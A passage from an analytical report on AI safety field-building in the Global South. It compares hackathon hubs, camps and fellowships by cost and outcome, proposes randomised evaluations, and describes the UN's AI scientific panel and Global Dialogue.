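| Reports in the top 20% worldwide | 6 | 1 |
| Cost per report in the top 20% | $572 | $2,275 |

Mexico looks far cheaper per report, and Bogotá looks far cheaper per highly ranked report. (Gelves's table has only 14 reports from the two Mexican cities, perhaps because teams stated their own locations. On that count a Mexican report cost about $163, which is still much less than in Bogotá.)

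Selection probably explains a good part of the difference in ranking. Gelves had 179 applicants for about 40 places and accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out. Applicants had to describe a problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and Gelves gave priority to people who already knew something about AI safety. The Mexican organisers wanted to reach beginners. None of their participants had done research in the field, and only a handful had informal experience of it.

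Even so, most participants in Bogotá were also new to AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, 2 had published in the field and 9 had at most taken a course or read about it. Choosing people with a workable idea may therefore have mattered more than choosing people with experience. Bogotá also had more mentors per participant. Six speakers stayed to help the 33 participants, and three more people helped online. Mexico had six mentors for 65 participants, although speakers and judges helped there too.

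Food accounts for more of the difference in cost between Bogotá and Mexico than venues do. Bogotá spent $1,594 on seven full meals and snacks, or $145 per report, which is more than Mexico's entire cost per report. Universities and a state innovation centre gave Mexico free venues, while the house in Bogotá cost $528. Without that expense, each Bogotá report would still have cost about $264.

Neither total includes the organisers' time. Gelves prepared the Bogotá event over six weeks with help from a few others, while a team of six in Mexico took about three months. If Gelves worked 20 hours a week and the six organisers in Mexico each worked five hours a week for 12 weeks, their time at $10 an hour would add $1,200 in Bogotá and $3,600 in Mexico. The cost per report would rise to $421 in Bogotá and $309 in Mexico, and the gap between them would shrink from $192 to $112. The hours are guesses,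 but they show that the organisers' unpaid work could easily be worth more than all the recorded expenses.

Apart's central costs are missing too. If all six winners received the advertised $1,000, prizes came to about $28 for each of the 216 reports, before any spending on staff or judging.

The rankings are also less precise than they look. Electric Sheep and Apart Research promised judges from the participants' own region in their Bengaluru announcement, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. If Indian judges marked more strictly than Colombian ones, two equally good reports could have received very different ranks.

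Which format is better therefore depends on the organiser's goal. Someone who wants strong reports from a weekend has reason to copy Bogotá's application question, while someone who wants to introduce many students to the field would get more for the money from Mérida's format. Only 4 of the 19 Mexican reports reached the top half worldwide, but that may not be the right test for a first attempt by beginners.

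### Results in Africa and Asia

For the African and Asian hubs, the best available figures are the report counts and rankings in Gelves's table. Grouped by region, they look like this:

| Where the team was | Hubs | Reports | In the top 20% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American hub cities | 7 | 45 | 14 | 31% |
| Asian hub cities | 5 | 52 | 10 | 19% |
| African hub cities | 5 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
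| Elsewhere | – | 87 | about 13 | about 15% |

The African and Asian hubs did about as well as the average, since a fifth of all reports are in the top 20% by definition. Latin America's lead depends largely on Bogotá. Without that hub, the region's share falls to 24%.

The table doesn't show that meeting in person led to better work. Teams in hub cities were more likely than others to reach the top 20% but less likely to reach the top 10% (8% of their reports did, against about 13% of the rest). Four of the six winning teams, including the African winner and both from Asia-Pacific, came from outside the hub cities. Some of the teams in hub cities may have worked from home, which further weakens the comparison. Hubs may do more to keep people participating than to improve their reports.

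New Delhi produced the most reports, 21, with two in the top 20%. Da Nang's event page lists 16 attendees, but the city produced only one report, which reached the top 5%. In Africa, Cape Town had 14 reports with three in the top 20%, Johannesburg nine with two, and Harare four with one. Lusaka's four reports and the one from Dodoma, Tanzania, were outside the top 20%.

Sign-up numbers are a poor guide to turnout. In Bengaluru, 81 people signed up and teams produced 14 reports. If teams there averaged three people, roughly the average in Mexico, about 42 people finished. In Johannesburg, the event page of AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* showed three people signed up, but teams produced nine reports. Most participants there must have signed up later or registered directly with Apart.

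Cape Town had hosted sites for Apart's hackathons before. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* lists 13 attendees in November 2025 and two at another event that began in January 2026. The 14 reports in June suggest much more interest, perhaps because of the regional theme, the reserved prize or better advertising. The Johannesburg hub asked teams to focus on the harms most likely to arise where Africans use AI, a theme that may attract people who would skip a weekend on technical AI governance.

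### Did participants move into the field?

In a survey after the Bogotá event, 14 of 16 respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety work, and one more said they already worked in it. Those 14 were 42% of the 33 people who attended. If all 17 people who didn't answer were also trying, the share would be 94%. The true share is probably nearer 42%, because people who enjoyed the weekend and plan to continue have more reason to fill in a survey. Gelves also advises readers to treat the result with caution.

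Trying to enter a field is also different from finding a job in it, and some participants probably planned to enter the field before they arrived, since the hub favoured applicants interested in AI safety. An older funding request from Apart, Manifund's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, reports a smaller effect. Participants in earlier hackathons said that taking part had raised their chance of a career in AI safety by about 9%. Both results can be true, because someone whose chance rises from 60% to 65% can honestly report trying to enter the field even though the hackathon made little difference.

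Only a little over 1% of hackathon participants have gone on to Apart's fellowship. Apart Research's *About* lists more than 8,700 participants and more than 100 fellows. At that rate, a hub with 33 people would produce a fellow about once in every three events. Mexico has already done better, since Apart chose one of Mexico's projects, on how a middle power can protect its sovereignty over AI, for the fellowship.

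The fellowship may not have room for many more fellows. In December 2025, Apart Research told donors that it was at capacity and couldn't support all its qualified applicants without more money. In that case, more hackathons would mostly increase the number of applicants it can't support.

### What went wrong

The weekend in Bogotá began badly. Gelves had handed the opening remarks to a volunteer without checking the material, and neither the remarks nor the recorded introduction that followed held people's attention. The organisers also hadn't published a list of participants, so people struggled to form teams. One strong participant left partly because there was no easy way to find good collaborators.

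The house had unreliable internet and there were no computing credits, so people used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing, costs that a hub is supposed to remove. The strongest technical mentors were available only online because most of Colombia's top experts in technical AI safety live abroad. Technical teams asked for more help in person.

Sunday was also the day of a national election, which Gelves hadn't thought to plan around. One of the best applicants had to work at a polling station, and others arrived late or left early. Of the 33 people who came on Friday, 24 were still working on Sunday, and 25 submitted a report. The organisers had prepaid food for 40 people for the whole weekend.

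Advertising on LinkedIn cost about $180 and brought in one application. Messages to WhatsApp groups and around 50 professors worked far better. Gelves used AI agents to find the groups, draft the messages and build a website for about $330. Gelves was a first-time organiser with a full-time job and did all of this alone in six weeks, which would hardly have been possible a few years earlier.

In Mexico, many participants expected to build a product instead of doing research. The organisers discovered this in a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, early enough for mentors to redirect the teams. They also thought that introductory talks in the months before the event had clearly improved the proposals, and that running the event mainly in Spanish had removed a barrier. Both claims are plausible, but there was no comparison group for either.

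Gelves believes that the extra application question predicts the quality of a report better than credentials do. Checking this would require comparing the scores of people who gave strong and weak answers, but the hub had turned away most of those who gave weak ones. The sign-up form for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* in November 2026 also asks what applicants want to work on, but answering is optional.

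### Follow-up after the weekend

Gelves wrote about a month after the event and the Mexican team seven weeks after it, which was too early to know who would find a job. In Bogotá, nine of the 16 survey respondents were continuing their project or starting related work. The organisers had since held a picnic and individual meetings, shared job openings and pointed people to BlueDot's courses. One of the speakers was discussing a local research group on AI control, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. In Mexico, Montalvo and colleagues reported that three research centres and the Jalisco state government had shown interest in the work.

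These courses and hackathons don't yet give participants a place to continue their research. According to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, even Buenos Aires, the region's strongest hub, has no permanent laboratory to develop work from weekend hackathons into a research programme.

Gelves argues that the Bogotá group is short of organisers' time, not talent or money. But the organisers are short of time because nobody pays them for it, so this is a funding problem too. If a full-time organiser in Bogotá cost $24,000 a year, the same money would pay for seven more weekends like the one in June. With 179 applicants for about 40 places, the hub could fill several of those weekends, but participants who want to keep working afterwards would still depend on an organiser's free evenings. Hiring the organiser looks like the better use of the money, provided that funders then check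 what happens to participants. The German branch of AI Safety Collab has recommended a survey three months after each course, and the hackathon hubs could do the same for everyone who attended.

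## Camps, fellowships and training held in the region

Camps and fellowships give people longer with a teacher or mentor than a weekend hackathon does, and some pay enough for participants to stop other work. Who can come depends largely on the programme's length and pay. An engineer in Medellín might take ten days off for a camp, but could join a three-month fellowship only if it replaced their salary.

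| Programme | Format | What participants get | Whom it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 8–10 days in person | Teaching, some travel money | People who want to work on AI safety |
| Condor Camp (now closed) | Residential camp | Teaching and discussion | Students in Brazil, later also South Africa |
| Carreras con Impacto | 14 weeks, part-time | A mentor | Latin American students |
| ILINA | A seminar, then research | A mentor, $12,000 | Recent African graduates |
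| Cape Town fellowship | 3 months, full-time | A mentor, $3,000 a month, housing | Researchers from any country |
| OpenSchool fellowship | 4 months online | Lectures, workshops, a group project | African officials and heads of institutions |
| ITU course | 1 week in Geneva | Exercises, help with a policy plan | Officials and experts from four continents |
| Global AI Safety Fellowship | 3–6 months at a partner organisation | Pay, living costs, coaching | Strong programmers from any country |

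### Short camps

ML4Good has run AI safety camps since 2022. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there when Gergő Gaspar interviewed her, said that a camp usually attracts 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 applicants and accept about 20, giving more weight to motivation and plans than to technical background. They added the interview because language models had made it harder to judge motivation from a written form. The interview lasts about 15 minutes, and hesitant English speakers may be at a disadvantage unless they can answer in their own language.

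An average camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, mostly for staff and the venue. Brazil and Colombia are much cheaper than Britain, and ML4Good has run an eight-day camp for 20 people for as little as €22,000. Its founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and concluded that camps were the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to full-time work on AI safety. Oliveira gave no figures for this. A camp place costs more than ten times as much as a place at the Bogotá hackathon, so to be better value, a camp would have to lead more than ten times the share of its participants into the field. That's possible, because a single weekend may lead hardly anyone to change career.

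For its ten-day camp in Colombia, ML4Good worked with a local group, AI Safety Colombia, and looked for Latin Americans with some coding experience. Its first camp in Asia, held in Singapore in September 2025, had 14 participants from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, China, Japan and Taiwan. At the time of Oliveira's interview, ML4Good paid at most €180 towards each person's travel, which would cover a bus ride within Colombia but not most flights from Tokyo to Singapore.

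Oliveira said participants get little follow-up apart from occasional meetups and news. Bogotá has a local group that returning participants can join, but those who go home to cities without one have to continue on their own.

Condor Camp began in Brazil as a camp on threats to humanity's future in general. One edition focused on AI safety, according to FGV, a Brazilian university that had seven students there. Two past participants returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator. The camp also relied on local groups to find students. In *1 year update on impactRIO*, an AI safety group in Rio de Janeiro reports that 11 of its organisers and members applied to Condor Camp and five got in, and that six other students won places after the group advertised more widely. Eight people from the group also applied to ML4Good. A student who took part in impactRIO, Condor Camp and ML4Good could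 be counted as a success by all three, so adding up their results would overstate the total.

Condor Camp was expensive by the region's standards. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $652,465 in *Condor Camp* (2024), after an earlier grant of $301,197. Together they come to about $954,000, more than the $800,000 that *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* estimated for all of Coefficient's AI safety funding in the region. Both grants came from a budget for catastrophic risks in general, which may be why the estimate left out some of this money.

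### What the surveys in South Africa show

In November 2024, Condor Camp's organisers ran a camp for 24 people in South Africa with local partners. Their report on Manifund gives results as percentages, but these represent small numbers of people. Eight participants applied for entry-level positions, including Impact Academy's programmes and a fellowship at Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two got further. Six were building up local activity, and participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two people helped with evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute.

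The organisers also surveyed participants before and after the camp, which few programmes do. Both surveys asked what stood in the way of entering AI safety, and the organisers calculated both sets of percentages as if 25 people had answered. But only 18 people seem to have rated the camp, since seven of them are reported as 38.89%. If the same 18 answered the later question about barriers, its percentages should be higher, which would considerably change the comparison with the first survey.

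| Barrier | Before | After, if 25 answered | After, if 18 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 60% | 32% | 44% |
| Lack of contacts | 44% | 36% | 50% |
| Unclear career path | 44% | 32% | 44% |
| Lack of funding | 20% | 40% | 56% |

Participants worried less about their knowledge and more about funding, whether or not only 18 people answered. If only 18 did, the improvement on contacts and career paths disappears. Participants may worry more about funding because people who learn how a field works also learn how few paid places it has, so the extra worry doesn't necessarily mean that the camp failed. It does suggest that a camp should tell participants where they can apply for money.

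*Manifund's AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp* lists "No counterfactual impact" among the project's risks, meaning that the camp might not change anything. The organisers planned to address this by choosing students who were new to AI safety, since they were less likely to have been about to enter the field already. But a gifted student at Stellenbosch who had never heard of AI safety in 2024 could easily have found it a year later, so choosing newcomers reduces the risk but doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway.

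### Fourteen weeks with a mentor

Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact") offers Latin American students online courses on AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, and mentors a few of them. SMalagon, Alvarado and colleagues (2024), in *Carreras con Impacto*, report that the organisation accepted 351 of 1,449 applicants for the courses, and about 236 finished. Students could then propose a project, and 10 of the 62 proposals won 14 weeks of mentoring, so fewer than 1% of the original applicants received a mentor. Mentored students worked at least 10 hours a week.

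Only three of the ten projects were about AI. One compared the protection of biometric data in Latin America and the EU, another reproduced research on the inner workings of language models, and the third examined an American scheme to share computing power with researchers. Fernando Avalos and Jose Gelves, who did the last two, also co-founded an AI safety group in Colombia. Gelves later ran the Bogotá hub of the June 2026 hackathon and dedicated its write-up to Avalos's memory.

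Two founders out of three AI projects is a good result, though both might have started their groups without a mentor, since people who start groups tend to be unusually determined. The programme asked its first mentees what they would have done without it. Of those who answered, 63.6% said that they wouldn't have learned about catastrophic risks or how to compare the importance of global problems, and 72.7% said that they wouldn't have carried out their project. These percentages match seven and eight people out of 11.

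The answer about projects is less informative than it looks. Few students would spend 140 hours on a policy paper that nobody had asked for, so most would give the same answer about any programme that required one. It would be more useful to know how they would otherwise have spent that time, because a student who would have worked on another AI safety project gained much less than one who would have worked in a shop.

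Miguel Alvarado, one of the organisers, said that most applicants came from outside effective altruism. Programmes that recruit through effective altruism groups would probably have missed many of them. Oliveira named reaching new audiences as one of ML4Good's main challenges.

### ILINA and its research agenda

ILINA is for people who want to research AI governance from an African perspective. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, took a first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and has taught there, according to *CSER's Cecil Abungu*, a profile from a research centre in Cambridge. ILINA's junior fellows first take a seminar and then do research with a mentor. On Manifund, the programme asked for money to pay each junior fellow a $12,000 stipend, comparable to what other fellowships on severe AI risks pay, and to cover travel to conferences. The stipend equals 20 months' pay for a graduate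 who would otherwise earn $600 a month.

The research agenda has moved closer to the decisions that African governments face. *ILINA Program's 2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* was mainly about catastrophic risks. It asked how to get governments in the Global South, defined to exclude China and the "Asian Tigers", to worry more about existential dangers from AI, and what those governments could do to make AI development safer. *ILINA Program's ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* has seven areas, and three of them are specifically about Africa or the Global South:

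- policy recommendations for African governments, including ones based on new data about AI's effects in African countries
- how countries that borrow from EU law should adapt it to their own capacity and goals
- ways in which advanced AI could cause harm in Global South settings

The other four areas are whistleblower protection, tests of how people could misuse AI, AI agents, and how existing law applies to large-scale harm.

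The second topic is the problem of the regulator with five engineers. A fellow could go through the EU's AI Act article by article and estimate how many inspectors each duty would require in Kenya. A fellow in Brussels could attempt the same study but would find it much harder to learn what a Kenyan regulator does day to day.

ILINA reports that it has helped Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but the request gives no numbers. A list of alumni with their current employers and countries would show how many have stayed in Africa, and a small programme could make one in an afternoon.

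### How African the Cape Town fellowship was

Fellows in the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship study how AI systems and people can work together without causing harm, for example by preventing AI agents from colluding. AI Safety South Africa ran the first round from January to April 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research. *University of Cape Town's Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation (2025)* advertised 12 places. Ten fellows took part, about one in 100 applicants, according to *Cooperative AI Foundation's Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

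The ten fellows came from eight countries: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. At least six came from outside Africa, one for each non-African country, so between two and four came from Africa. An advertisement for the programme, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, promised that at least 30% of fellows would be from South Africa. If the organisers kept that promise, three fellows were South African and each of the other seven countries had one, so four of the ten came from Africa.

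At the planned $20,500 per fellow, ten places cost about $205,000, or roughly $51,000 per African fellow if four of the fellows were African. The organisers told donors on Manifund that they also wanted to make Cape Town a global hub and connect local researchers with mentors abroad. A cohort of ten South Africans would have done less for either aim. But a donor whose main aim is to train Africans should ask about the fellows' nationalities as well as the programme's location.

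Most of the expertise also came from elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, from institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, and none from an African university. People based in Cape Town managed the research day to day. This arrangement makes sense while the region has few senior researchers in the subject, though the fellows' strongest professional ties may then be with people in Boston or London.

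The fellowship built some local connections. More than 80 people came to its closing event at the University of Cape Town. In March, fellows presented their work at a workshop that the Policy Innovation Lab co-hosted at Stellenbosch University. A researcher from the lab spoke there about studying the inner workings of AI models to adapt them to African settings.

Fellows' prospects after the three months depend on whether someone in the region can employ them. The advertisement mentioned possible positions at the University of Cape Town's AI safety hub. *University of Cape Town's About the Hub* lists plans for an honours course in AI safety, more fellowships, and a curriculum on AI diplomacy for African policymakers. If the university carries out these plans, the courses would provide teaching work every year, which a fellowship that depends on donations can't guarantee.

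Africans may make up a smaller share of the next fellowship in the city. PIBBSS, which helped with the first one, is hosting about 20 researchers there from November 2026 to February 2027. It pays the same $3,000 a month and covers one return flight. Applicants from all countries are eligible, but the call for applications reserves no places for Africans. The fellowship is also aimed at people with a doctorate or similar research experience.

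*Research ICT Africa's RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows (2026)* describes a smaller programme in the same region that recruits very differently. The three-month fellowship takes four people who have a doctorate from a Southern African university or are studying for one. They help to develop the institute's own framework for research on just AI, so the region supplies the research questions as well as the venue. But the fellowship can't train many people, and its fellows don't get the Cape Town programme's access to leading technical mentors.

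### Training people who already have power

The Techplomacy Foundation, which publishes a magazine on technology and diplomacy, has proposed COMPASS, a ten-week online course for civil servants in the Global South. Its main argument for the course is that someone who finishes a research fellowship may still need years to reach a job with influence over policy. The foundation is seeking $109,200 on Manifund, or $1,820 per person, to train 60 officials with roughly 5 to 15 years' experience.

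The budget for one Cape Town fellow would therefore pay for 11 officials. But COMPASS takes only six to eight hours a week, while a Cape Town fellow works full time for three months, or about 500 hours. Per hour of training, the fellowship costs less than twice as much. COMPASS may still be better value, since an official who learns to spot a bad vendor claim can use that skill at the next tender. The foundation had raised no outside money for COMPASS at the time of the request, so there are no results yet.

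The OpenSchool Initiative has finished a similar programme for Africans, a four-month online fellowship. It received 872 applications from 22 countries, shortlisted 70 people and graduated 55, according to *allAfrica's Nigeria (2026)*. Volunteers spent nearly seven months preparing the fellowship. The graduates included vice chancellors, ministry directors, bankers and security officials, few of whom could have left work for three months in Cape Town.

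Participants worked in teams on AI policy for Ubuntia, an invented African country with a young population and uneven access to technology. This gave people from many countries a common problem, and probably let them criticise bad policy without embarrassing their own ministers. But an official from Ghana, for example, would still have to work out which parts of Ubuntia's policy fit Ghanaian law. COMPASS plans to have each official write a memo on a problem in their own institution. This is harder to teach, but officials can use the work more easily afterwards.

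Microsoft was a partner in the OpenSchool fellowship, and Google contributed to it. Both companies sell AI to governments, so they have an interest in what officials learn about buying and regulating it. This doesn't prove the teaching was biased, and the organisers may have had few other ways to find expert speakers. A session led by someone who has negotiated against these companies would be a sensible safeguard.

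Abba Muhammad Gadanya, who led the project, said that decisions in ministries, universities and regulators would be a better measure of success than certificates. That is the right standard, and it is fairly easy to check, because the organisers could ask all 55 graduates after a year whether their institution had adopted a policy, changed a contract or rejected a system, and what part they had played.

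Another online fellowship, run by Nigeria's Policy Innovation Centre with support from the philanthropy Luminate, brings together more than 50 mid-level and senior professionals, including journalists and regulators, for 12 weeks. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance* quotes Carol Odero, a Kenyan technology journalist who wanted to show innovators an alternative to leaving AI ungoverned.

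The ITU course brought officials to Europe instead. *EEAS's Capacity Development for Digital Transformation*, from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that 33 policymakers, regulators and experts from 31 countries spent a week in Geneva and drew up five-year plans for AI governance. At least 29 of those countries must have had only one participant. That person can go home with contacts in 30 other countries but no colleague who took the course, and the ministry could lose everything it gained if they move to another department. For the price of the flights, the EU could perhaps have trained several people from each of a few ministries in Nairobi or Panama City.

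The EU paid for the course, and its ambassador used the opening speech to highlight the EU's AI Act. Training is thus another way European rules can spread. Participants had a chance to adapt what they heard when they wrote a national plan, though a week is very little time to do so.

### Training at home or a placement abroad

Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship moves people to the established centres. According to *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!*, it offered three to six months of paid, full-time work at a partner organisation, with the chance of a permanent job for those who did well. Partners included the UK institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation. The fellowship sought people with a strong background in machine learning, usually including at least a year of professional programming.

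A technical researcher on a fellowship at the UK institute works with experienced colleagues every day and has a possible employer in the same building, whereas most participants in a camp in South Africa go home to a city with neither. Eight people from Condor Camp applied for entry-level positions, which shows that training at home can also be a step towards a placement abroad.

However, placements depend on visas. Impact Academy planned to let fellows with visa delays work from shared offices in other AI safety hubs, which helps only if at least one rich country will admit them. Impact Academy also offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. This may persuade a professor in Lagos to recommend a student, but people who already know the field are the most likely to see the offer.

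Placements also carry the risk, already seen in Latin America, that the best people never return. Axiom Futures, an Indian organisation that Impact Academy helped to set up, tried a compromise in its 2024 pilot. According to Axiom Futures, the pilot placed fellows in Bangalore for two months with a stipend, housing and office space, gave them mentors from leading AI safety organisations, and paid for a week in London. A week gives fellows time to meet people who might later collaborate with them or write a reference, but not enough time to settle there.

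The compromise probably suits technical work best, because a mentor in London can comment on code written in Bangalore. A future adviser to India's government needs to know officials in Delhi more than researchers in London, so a placement in an Indian ministry would serve them better than either half of the pilot.

### What a fair test would need

Many of these programmes report what their participants did next, but that doesn't show what difference the programme made. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the same limitation. It covers more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine major fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, and its preliminary results show that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. These fellowships choose people who are already committed and skilled, so many would have stayed in the field anyway. The analysis doesn't estimate how many, and its author was looking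 for help with that question.

Estimates of the effect itself are much lower. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) studied a programme that puts people into short-term research teams with a mentor. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they concluded that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. AI Safety Camp isn't a Global South programme, and its organisers commissioned the assessment. Still, if ML4Good had a similar effect, a camp of 20 would produce one or two extra researchers.

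The most reliable way to measure a programme's effect is to choose participants by lottery from suitable applicants, then follow both those selected and those not selected. *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment* (Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues) describes how the World Bank did this for a 12-week coding course in Medellín in 2016. Similar courses had reported that 60% to 100% of their graduates found jobs. In Medellín, the 120 people who took the course were no more likely than the comparison group to have a job more than six months later.

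The course's estimated effect on employment was an increase of half a percentage point, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 11. The team thought the course might help people get better jobs even if it didn't help more people find work.

The trial also had problems that AI safety programmes should expect. Of those who won a place, 140 turned it down, often because they had too little notice or the classroom was too far away. The organisers replaced them with people from the comparison group and left those who refused out of the analysis. This can bias the results, because people who can accept at short notice may differ from those who can't. A better method is to count everyone in the group they were drawn into, whether or not they attend. Many people in the comparison group also ignored the final survey, so the World Bank hired a firm to phone and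 visit them.

Chance can also hide even a large effect in a small programme. The table assumes that 20% of ML4Good's applicants would enter the field without a camp, and shows roughly how many people a trial would need for a four-in-five chance of detecting the camp's effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share entering the field: without camp, with camp | People in each group | Camps of 20 |
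|---|---|---|
| 20%, 35% | 140 | 7 |
| 20%, 30% | 290 | 15 |
| 20%, 25% | 1,100 | 55 |

ML4Good is the best placed of these programmes to try. It planned 12 camps in the year of Oliveira's interview and interviews twice as many people as it accepts. Applicants already agree to answer surveys after the camp if accepted, but ML4Good would need to ask the same of those it rejects. At 12 camps a year, it could detect a large effect within a year and a moderate one in 15 months, but a small one would take more than four years. The Cape Town fellowship, with ten fellows, couldn't detect any realistic effect from a single round.

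Organisers can avoid losing their best applicants to a lottery by admitting the strongest few directly and drawing lots only among people the interviewers can't choose between. The result would then apply only to applicants near the cutoff, but they are the ones who would gain or lose a place if the programme grew or shrank, so the programme's effect on them is what funders most need to know.

A course for officials could use a waiting list instead. COMPASS plans two groups of 30 in its first year. If it chose all 60 officials at once and drew lots to decide who started first, it could compare the two groups' work before the second group began, without turning any of them away. For example, both groups could review the same flawed contract for an AI system, and markers who don't know who has taken the course could count the problems each official finds. This would measure the officials' skill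 and not the course's effect on policy, but 30 people in each group would be enough to detect a large improvement.

The most useful evidence from the region will remain incomplete until someone runs a trial of this kind. Condor Camp measured the same barriers before and after, and Carreras con Impacto asked people what they would have done otherwise, but neither followed the people it turned down. Carreras con Impacto had 52 unsuccessful project proposals from students who had finished the same courses as the ten it chose. Emailing those 52 to ask where they work now and whether they went ahead with their projects would be an inexpensive first step.

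## Seats in international AI talks

Governments negotiate over AI in groups ranging from the seven-member G7 to the 193-member UN. Few countries from the Global South belong to the smaller groups. How much that matters depends partly on what a group is trying to agree on.

### Small groups and wide ones

Adan sets out both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. The article appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. It represents Adan's view, not the Centre's.

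Adan finds three reasons why rich countries prefer small groups. Smaller groups with more similar members usually agree faster. Only a few countries host the leading AI companies, so rules in those countries may address much of the world's risk. An agreement that starts small can also spread later. For example, the OECD and the G20 first discussed a global minimum tax on companies among themselves, and the plan now includes more than 130 countries.

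Adan's main reply is that AI capabilities also spread. As AI gets cheaper to build, many more countries will have people who can build dangerous systems, and some rules fail if even one country ignores them. Suppose 30 governments stop their researchers from publishing software that helps design biological weapons. If a laboratory in a 31st country posts similar software online, people in the first 30 can still download it. Adan expects governments to follow rules more reliably if they helped write them, and warns that early drafts can lock in wording that newcomers will reject.

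The historical evidence for this last point is weak. Adan cites two failed agreements led by rich countries, one on investment in the 1990s and one on counterfeit goods. But France pulled out of the investment talks, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement. Opposition inside rich countries therefore did at least as much damage as mistrust in the South.

Adan also argues that Southern experts know things that others don't, for example from labelling data for AI companies. Adan adds that it is unfair to leave people out of decisions that affect them. This fairness argument would hold even if a small group could do the job alone. The arguments about speed and spread depend much more on the subject of the agreement.

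| Agreement | Who has to join for it to work | Format that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models before release | The few countries whose companies build them | Small |
| Keeping dangerous biological design software offline | Every country where someone could publish it | Wide |
| A common format for reporting AI incidents | A few to begin with, though each new member adds information | Small at first, then open to all |
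| Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI | Each country for itself | National or regional |

Even where a small group is suitable, the existing ones may have the wrong members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a UN scientific panel showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A limit on training the most powerful models therefore depends more on those two countries than on the other 191 UN members. The G7 can agree faster than the UN partly because China isn't a member, but China's absence also makes the G7's agreements less useful for limiting training.

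Adan also predicted that countries left out of Western talks would join rival groups, and two such groups now exist. The United States leads Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Both took shape while the UN was preparing talks open to everyone, so access to the UN talks evidently didn't stop countries from wanting to join smaller groups. Pax Silica's newest members include Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Many of its signatories want reassurance, which the UN can't offer, that they will keep access to American models.

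### How the UN panel works

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. Experts can apply through an open call or be nominated by governments. The Secretary-General then proposes 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, or about 65 for each place.

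The panel's rules call for geographical and gender balance but don't reserve a number of places for each region. They allow at most two members of any nationality, so the 40-member panel must include at least 20 nationalities. The United States and China can have no more than four members between them, or 10%, although they have about 90% of the computing power, according to the panel's own figures. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

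The rules for selecting the panel's members are a compromise. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that many Southern governments wanted states to shape the panel, while many Western ones preferred independent experts chosen on merit. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but does not have to follow them.

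A panel chosen only on academic record might draw heavily on American and European universities, but a government can nominate someone who will defend its interests. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly voted on the list in February 2026 because it believed the expert nominated by Russia managed a large state-owned bank. Candidates must disclose such conflicts of interest, but having one doesn't automatically exclude them.

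The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states didn't vote. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans among the proposed members, so the United States opposed a panel on which it had as many experts as the rules allow. The list also includes experts from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda.

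The panel can influence talks only through its evidence. Its yearly report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the first one. This restriction makes the report easier for governments to accept, but it also limits what members can do with it. So a Southern member convinced that poorer countries need a computing fund can help document the shortage of computing power but can't use the report to call for the fund.

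### Who speaks at the Global Dialogue, and who pays

The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the 2026 meeting, and those of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the 2027 meeting.

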